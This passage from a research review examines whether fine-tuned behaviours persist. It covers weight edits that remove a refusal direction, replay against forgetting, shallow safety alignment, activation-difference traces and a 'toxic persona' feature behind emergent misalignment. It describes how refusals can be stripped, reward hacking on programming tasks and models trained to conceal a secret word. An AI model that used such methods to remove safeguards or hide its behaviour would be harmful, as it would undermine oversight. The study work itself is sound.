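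The effect of variety in the earlier data is less clear. Varied answers made refusals last longer in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, but the charter documents also varied in type, subject and intended audience, and the motive still did not last. In work by Tice and colleagues, long stories about kind and loyal AIs reduced misaligned choices much less than documents about specific decisions did. Varied wording probably helps a behaviour last, but the best evidence for this is the refusal experiment alone.

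### Editing the weights directly

Developers can also change behaviour by editing weights without training. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether such edits survive. They compared a model's internal activity on two sets of prompts, one that led it to refuse and one that didn't. The difference between the averages gives a direction $d$ associated with refusal. To remove the direction from what a layer writes, they replaced its weight matrix $W$ with

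$$W' = W - d\,d^{\top} W$$

For some models they removed only part of it. They also used a similar edit, with a plus sign, to strengthen a direction associated with short answers. They applied both edits to five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained all the weights on ordinary data. One group received supervised fine-tuning, and the other received reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model of human preferences scores the answers.

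| Average over five models | Original | After the edit | Then supervised fine-tuning | Then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of answers when asked to be brief (tokens) | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

Supervised fine-tuning restored much of the refusal behaviour, although only about 0.1% of its examples were refusals. It had less effect on answer length, and its data contained little that encouraged long answers. These results fit the idea that a behaviour fades when even a little of the later data opposes it. But Glass and colleagues did not vary the share of refusals, so they can't say how much opposing data is needed. They also warn against reading the table as a comparison of training methods, because the two groups used different data and settings. For example, the RLHF data included harmful prompts but no written refusals to imitate.

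Fine-tuning brought the behaviour back even though it reversed less than 1% of the weight edit in every run. The amount of the direction restored had no significant correlation with how far the behaviour came back. A developer who finds an edit intact in the weights therefore still has to test the model's answers.

Comparing a model with its original refusal rate can also hide an edit's lasting effect, because fine-tuning alone can change that rate. The SOLAR model refused 60% of harmful requests before the edit and 62% after the edit and fine-tuning, but the same fine-tuning raised the unedited model's rate to 79%. The edit therefore still seems to have lowered refusals by about 17 percentage points.

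### Reinforcement learning before harmful fine-tuning

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tested whether good behaviour can survive training on harmful data from one field. The researchers wrote realistic conversations to test fifteen traits, such as honesty and openness to correction, in twelve fields including health, law and education. These conversations, which rewarded the model for showing the traits, made up 5% of the data in a reinforcement-learning run. The researchers then fine-tuned the resulting model on bad medical advice, along with a copy from before the reinforcement learning.

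| Fall in score after training on bad medical advice | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment test | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's written rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The second model's bad behaviour stayed closer to the subject of the harmful data. Its smaller losses on the other tests can't just be due to a failure to learn the bad advice, because both models became much worse at medical advice.

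The experiment lacks the control needed to attribute its result to the beneficial traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues had a model with the same amount of reinforcement learning on standard data only, but they didn't include it in this comparison. They acknowledge that a long run of reinforcement learning might entrench existing behaviour whatever it rewards. They did use that control when they tested harmful instructions in the prompt instead of harmful training. An instruction to give bad medical guidance lowered the average score by 0.12 for the model trained on beneficial traits and by 0.25 for the control. This is better evidence that the traits themselves matter, but it doesn't show that they persist through further training, because an instruction leaves the weights unchanged.

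### Mixing in earlier data

Replay is a common defence against forgetting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains its effect with a simple model that produces old behaviour with probability $\beta$ and new behaviour otherwise. Under supervised fine-tuning, the log-odds of the old behaviour, $\phi$, change at the rate

$$\dot\phi = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[r_{\text{old}}(y)] - \beta$$

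where $r_{\text{old}}(y)$ is the probability that training example $y$ came from the old behaviour. If the data contains only new behaviour that is easy to tell from the old, the first term is close to zero and $\beta$ falls towards zero. If 10% of the examples show the old behaviour, $\beta$ settles at about 10%. A real network can do better, because it can learn to keep the old behaviour on some prompts and use the new one on others.

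Replay reduces forgetting even when the original data isn't available. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a substitute for the pretraining data cut forgetting about threefold in models trained with low-rank adapters, without reducing what they learned. Adding a small regularisation penalty cut it more than sevenfold. In *Replay on Demand* (2026), a public corpus substantially reduced forgetting in Qwen3.5 models, whose pretraining data is unpublished. With this substitute, however, the loss on held-out text was a less accurate guide to which skills the models were losing.

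Replay can also help with the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, pretrained small models on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of instructions, mathematics or code. To reach the same loss without replay, they would have needed 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much mathematics data and 1.09 times as much code data. Replay helped most when pretraining had included little of the target data. It no longer helped with code when three quarters of the code data had already appeared in pretraining.

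Replay doesn't fully make up for late exposure. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), models that had seen data from a specialised field during pretraining kept their advantage at every level of replay tested. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), tiny models that learned English and then Spanish forgot less English when the learning rate was high in pretraining and low in fine-tuning. Replay allowed fast fine-tuning at a high learning rate without the usual forgetting.

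The choice of replay data matters greatly for a developer with a curated set. Most of these methods protect what the model learned in pretraining, and generic data can weaken a behaviour learned later. When De la Fuente and Conmy mixed Qwen3-32B's own answers to general prompts into the impermanence training, the model kept its new behaviour and recovered most of the accuracy it had lost on graduate-level science questions through that training. When they added the same kind of answers only afterwards, accuracy recovered but the behaviour eroded.

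Later training has to include examples of the curated behaviour to preserve it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) tests this with small networks that first learned rules of conduct and then trained in a setting that rewarded only finishing the task. One type of network broke the rules more than 99% of the time after five encounters with each situation. With full replay of the earlier experience, the rate was about 12% even after roughly 21 encounters, close to what the theory predicted for the conduct it had learned.

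### Forgetting under different training methods

Reinforcement learning usually disturbs earlier skills less than supervised fine-tuning does. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, with dozens of settings for each method. When models trained by the two methods reached the same score on the new task, the reinforcement learning models kept nearly all of their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the supervised ones lost much more. The difference was largest in mathematics. The researchers used no penalty for straying from the base model, so such a penalty can't explain the difference.

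Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, so it tends to reinforce correct answers the model was already likely to give, whereas supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whatever answers the dataset contains. They tested this in their digit-sorting task by calculating the correct labels closest to the base model's distribution. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning itself.

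*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning on answers generated once by the initial model wasn't enough to prevent forgetting, but that generating new answers before each pass reduced it substantially. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the match between model and data matters too. Fine-tuning on worked solutions from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. On one science benchmark, the fine-tuned Qwen model scored higher than the models trained by reinforcement learning.

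A developer could therefore limit forgetting by having the model rewrite the curated examples in its own words. When de la Fuente and Conmy taught a small Qwen model concern for animal welfare, training on its own rewrites preserved more of its science accuracy than training on GPT-4.1's rewrites, but produced a weaker version of the trait.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, even when the resulting model's outputs were no closer to the base model's. KL divergence from the base model therefore doesn't fully explain how well those circuits survive further training.

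A model that keeps its old skills may still lose a recently taught motive. When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model on assignments that fitted both motives, earlier midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control. When they used reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both the midtrained model and the control came to prefer the cheapest crew. This may be because finding the lowest price is easier than applying several rules in order, so it earned the reward more reliably. In a version with written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but then chose the cheapest crew.

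Results from the large developers are also mixed. Baines and colleagues cite Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that the benefits of training on documents about a model's principles persisted through reinforcement learning, and Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when the model was later trained to reason.

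## Evidence from inside the models

A model that stops producing an output after fine-tuning may have lost the ability to produce it, or may only have stopped using that ability. If the ability remains, it should return quickly when later training requires it, so the change in behaviour may not persist. Behaviour alone rarely shows which has happened. Researchers therefore compare the model's weights, or its activations (the numbers it computes from its weights and the input text), before and after fine-tuning to see whether the new data changed the model extensively or made a small change that left most of it intact.

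### The shape of the weight change

A thin change should be simple, and one measure of a matrix's simplicity is its rank, the number of independent directions in it. *Behemoth* (2026) taught a small network synthetic facts and then fine-tuned all its layers to alter one of them. Fewer than 40 of a possible 256 directions accounted for 95% of the change in a layer's weights. Training fewer layers gave similar results and lowered the rank further, in some cases tenfold. Rank therefore depends on the training set-up as well as on what the model learned.

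How concentrated a fine-tuning update appears depends on how it is measured. The comparisons with random noise in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) produced different results for different measures of rank. Many models also store each weight to only two or three significant digits, so rounding can cancel small updates and make a change look confined to a few weights.

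### Changes at the start of an answer

A change can also be thin in that it affects only part of each answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base versions on harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two versions was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

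The first few tokens of an answer can be enough to make a base model refuse. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests. When researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned that an answer that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training only had to make those opening words more likely.

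Supervised fine-tuning favours this solution because the loss pushes up a token's score in proportion to one minus its current probability. A first word at 1% gets a push of 0.99, while a later word at 95% gets 0.05. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the rest is easy to predict, so training on it changes the model little. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives the same explanation.

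A change concentrated in the first few tokens is easy to undo. When Qi and colleagues trained a safe model on data that contradicted its refusals, its predictions for those tokens changed most. Penalising large changes to these predictions made the safety training last longer. The change doesn't have to be concentrated there. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment before deciding how to answer, and the divergence spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision.

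Reinforcement learning on mathematics also changes few tokens, but they are scattered through the answer. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by different methods. The next-token probabilities barely changed at more than 83% of positions in one version and 98% in the other. The average change was largest at the start of the answer and rose slightly again near the end.

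The team then tested whether these few positions caused the improvement. They let the base model write solutions to competition problems, but took the next token from the more lightly changed version wherever the two disagreed strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per solution, or 4%, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model. In the opposite test, inserting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions lowered accuracy to 8%. At the positions that changed, the trained model's first choice was usually among the base model's top three.

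This is good evidence that training mostly changed the probabilities of options the base model already had. But the experiment used the trained model to find the right positions, so it doesn't show that the base model could have found them or that the change in the weights was small.

Supervised fine-tuning changes more of the answer. In the Qwen team's comparison, it raised divergence throughout the answer, though still most at the start. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), the supervised model's first choice matched the base model's at 78.9% of positions and fell outside the base model's top three at 5.5%. Many of the shifted words concerned formatting and description. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) summarises an earlier comparison, which also found that instruction-trained models differ from their base models mainly in stylistic words.

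### Splitting one answer's computation in two

Token probabilities show only the end of the computation. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure the contribution of fine-tuning along the way. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers, $x$. If $f$ is the output of layer $l$, the fine-tuned model's update splits exactly into two parts:

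$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \underbrace{f_{\text{base}}(x_l)}_{\text{pretraining part}} + \underbrace{f_{\text{tuned}}(x_l) - f_{\text{base}}(x_l)}_{\text{fine-tuning part}}$$

Adding up each part over all layers at the last token of the prompt gives two totals, $P$ and $F$. The tuning contribution, or TuCo, is

$$\mathrm{TuCo} = \frac{\|F\|}{\|P\| + \|F\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the sum of the absolute values. If $\|P\|$ is 80 and $\|F\|$ is 20, TuCo is 0.2.

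TuCo is usually higher on the kind of text that models see in fine-tuning than on the kind they see in pretraining. For eight of nine models, a randomly chosen chat prompt had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen piece of web text at least 89% of the time, and for the ninth the figure was 63%. TuCo also tended to be lower on prompts that got around a model's safety training.

Nuti and colleagues checked that the fine-tuning part affects behaviour by scaling it by factors from 0.75 to 1.25 in every layer. Increasing this part by 25% in Llama 2 13B raised agreement with statements of Christian belief by 24%. Choosing the best factor for each subject also improved average accuracy on a broad knowledge test by 1 to 3%.

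The TuCo paper proves that the final activations of the pretrained and fine-tuned models must be close if the fine-tuning share is small at every layer. But the bound includes a factor $(1+K)^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $K$ is the most that a pretrained layer can amplify a change in its input. With $K = 1$ and 32 layers, that factor is about 4 billion, so a small share guarantees very little in practice. The split also doesn't isolate what pretraining alone would have done, because from the second layer on, the pretraining part receives inputs that fine-tuning has already altered. TuCo measures how large the contribution of fine-tuning is, not what it contains or how easily further training would remove it.

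### Readable traces on unrelated text

The content of a change can be surprisingly easy to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 pieces of web text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning data. They took the activations $h$ from the middle layer at each of the first five tokens and averaged the difference over the $N$ texts:

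$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}_{j}(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}_{j}(x_i)\big)$$

If fine-tuning affected the model only on the subject of its training data, this average should contain little about that subject. To read the average, the researchers inserted it into a prompt that makes the model name the word an activation stands for. Separately, they added it to the activations while the model answered ordinary questions.

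Both methods revealed the training subject. For a model that had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the words included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". When a model had been trained on false facts about baking, adding the difference made it answer a request for a joke with recipes. The tests covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI investigator that saw these results and could ask five questions identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% when it had 50 questions but no activation differences.

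Minder and colleagues tested whether the readable trace affects the model's behaviour. As the fine-tuned model processed text, they replaced the component of its activations along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's value. This made predictions of the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models and predictions of ordinary web text better in two. The improvement on web text suggests overfitting, in which the model lowered its loss by favouring the training documents' shared subject in every context. The test shows that the trace helps the model predict the fine-tuning documents, but not that it stores the false facts.

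Mixing other data into the training set weakens the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 documents of false facts and added between 4,000 and 80,000 web texts. Even 4,000 reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts, the investigator could no longer reliably identify the subject, and with twice as much web text, adding the difference to the activations barely affected the subject of the answers. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

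Broad chat training left little or no trace. A varied curated set may therefore leave much less of a trace than a narrow one, even if it changes behaviour more. Using fewer documents also weakened both the trace and the learning, and most curated sets contain far fewer than 40,000 documents.

A weak trace in this test can still show up in another. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that the two models give to every possible next token on unrelated text, and listed the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most often. The list revealed the subject of the fine-tuning data better than activation differences did at every mixing ratio, including two parts web text to one part fine-tuning data. In a model trained on false facts about both baking and programming, the method separated the two subjects. It also found a group of fragments in capital letters from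 the headings of the training documents, so the model had learned the documents' formatting as well as their content.

Newer methods try to describe the difference more directly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) estimates how the difference would affect the model's final layer and interprets that effect instead. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that turns activations into sentences. This method recovered the secret word from most models trained to conceal one. The most informative activations came before the user's prompt, where the difference can't depend on the user's question. However, the method did worse than the best existing methods at detecting emergent misalignment.

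### Features that control misalignment

Wang and colleagues looked for the internal cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation into a few active features from a learned set, here of 2.1 million. They compared the features before and after training on bad advice or insecure code, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They tested each by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes.

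Ten features had the strongest effect. Steering the original GPT-4o towards them produced misaligned answers, and steering misaligned models away from them reduced the misalignment. The strongest feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. The increase in the toxic persona feature's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison.

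Steering in both directions is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation is. It supports the idea that training on bad advice makes an existing character more prominent, and it fits the mixture account of fine-tuning. But the researchers had trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's pretraining data, so it had to describe the change using features from pretraining and could have missed anything new. Also, no single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model. Steering with the toxic persona feature, for example, made the model recommend illegal acts but didn't make it less factually accurate.

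The feature can also change before the behaviour does. It rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, well below the share at which misaligned answers appeared. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Developers could use such features as an early warning, but Wang and colleagues caution that theirs was an easy case, because they already knew which behaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow.

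### Old abilities beneath a new behaviour

Small models whose abilities the experimenter controls are the easiest place to test whether the old behaviour remains under the new one. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained networks to count how often the letter *a* appears in a string, then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In the fine-tuning data, there was always one more *b* than *a*, so a network could succeed by counting *a* and adding one.

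After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the networks' ability to count *a*, which suggests that fine-tuning had made only a small addition to the original computation. Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. However, they had built a shortcut into the data, which made a wrapper the easiest solution. When they removed the shortcut and raised the learning rate, the internal computation did change in a related network whose original program they had written by hand.

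They also fine-tuned small story-writing models to avoid plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Before this retraining, two of the models wrote twists in 12% of their stories, the same rate as a control that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, they reached 44% and 56%, compared with 31% for the control. This suggests that the ability to write twists had survived the first fine-tuning, but nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on only 16 stories.

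More recent work suggests that a shallow change can become a deep one if training continues. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, small networks fine-tuned on data that omitted certain grammar rules stopped using those rules early in fine-tuning. The networks could still interpret the rules in a prompt, and lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more steps.

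The two changes also respond differently to the learning rate $\eta$. The usual training algorithm makes each step about $\eta$ in size. After $t$ steps in a consistent direction, a weight has moved by about $\eta t$, but after $t$ random steps it has moved by only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Covering a distance $d$ therefore takes about $d/\eta$ steps in the first case and $(d/\eta)^2$ in the second. Consistent with this, cutting the learning rate to a third made the behaviour take three times as long to disappear and the underlying ability nine times as long. The researchers conclude that the data itself removes the behaviour, while accumulated noise in the updates slowly erodes the ability. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights could prevent the loss of the ability.

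The same happened with real text. A small model trained on English and French, then on English alone, stopped writing French long before 100 steps of English-only training. If the researchers brought French back at that stage, the model recovered it immediately. After about 100 steps, its internal representation of French began to break down, and relearning became much slower. In code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers found a similar gap between the change in output and the breakdown of the representation only in some cases.

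A short run at a low learning rate on a small curated set is therefore more likely to leave the old behaviour recoverable. That helps if the developer wants to keep general skills, but is a problem if the aim is to remove something. The step counts don't carry over to other models, so a developer can only find out which stage a particular model has reached by retraining it.

Internal measurements are less informative about how long the new behaviour will last. The weight-editing experiments showed that a trace can survive even when the behaviour doesn't. A direct test would measure the traces in many models that had learned the same behaviour, train them all on the same unrelated data, and check whether the traces predict how much of the behaviour each model keeps. It would need large models with ordinary fine-tuning, because most of the evidence so far comes from small networks or from models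 that researchers gave one odd trait.
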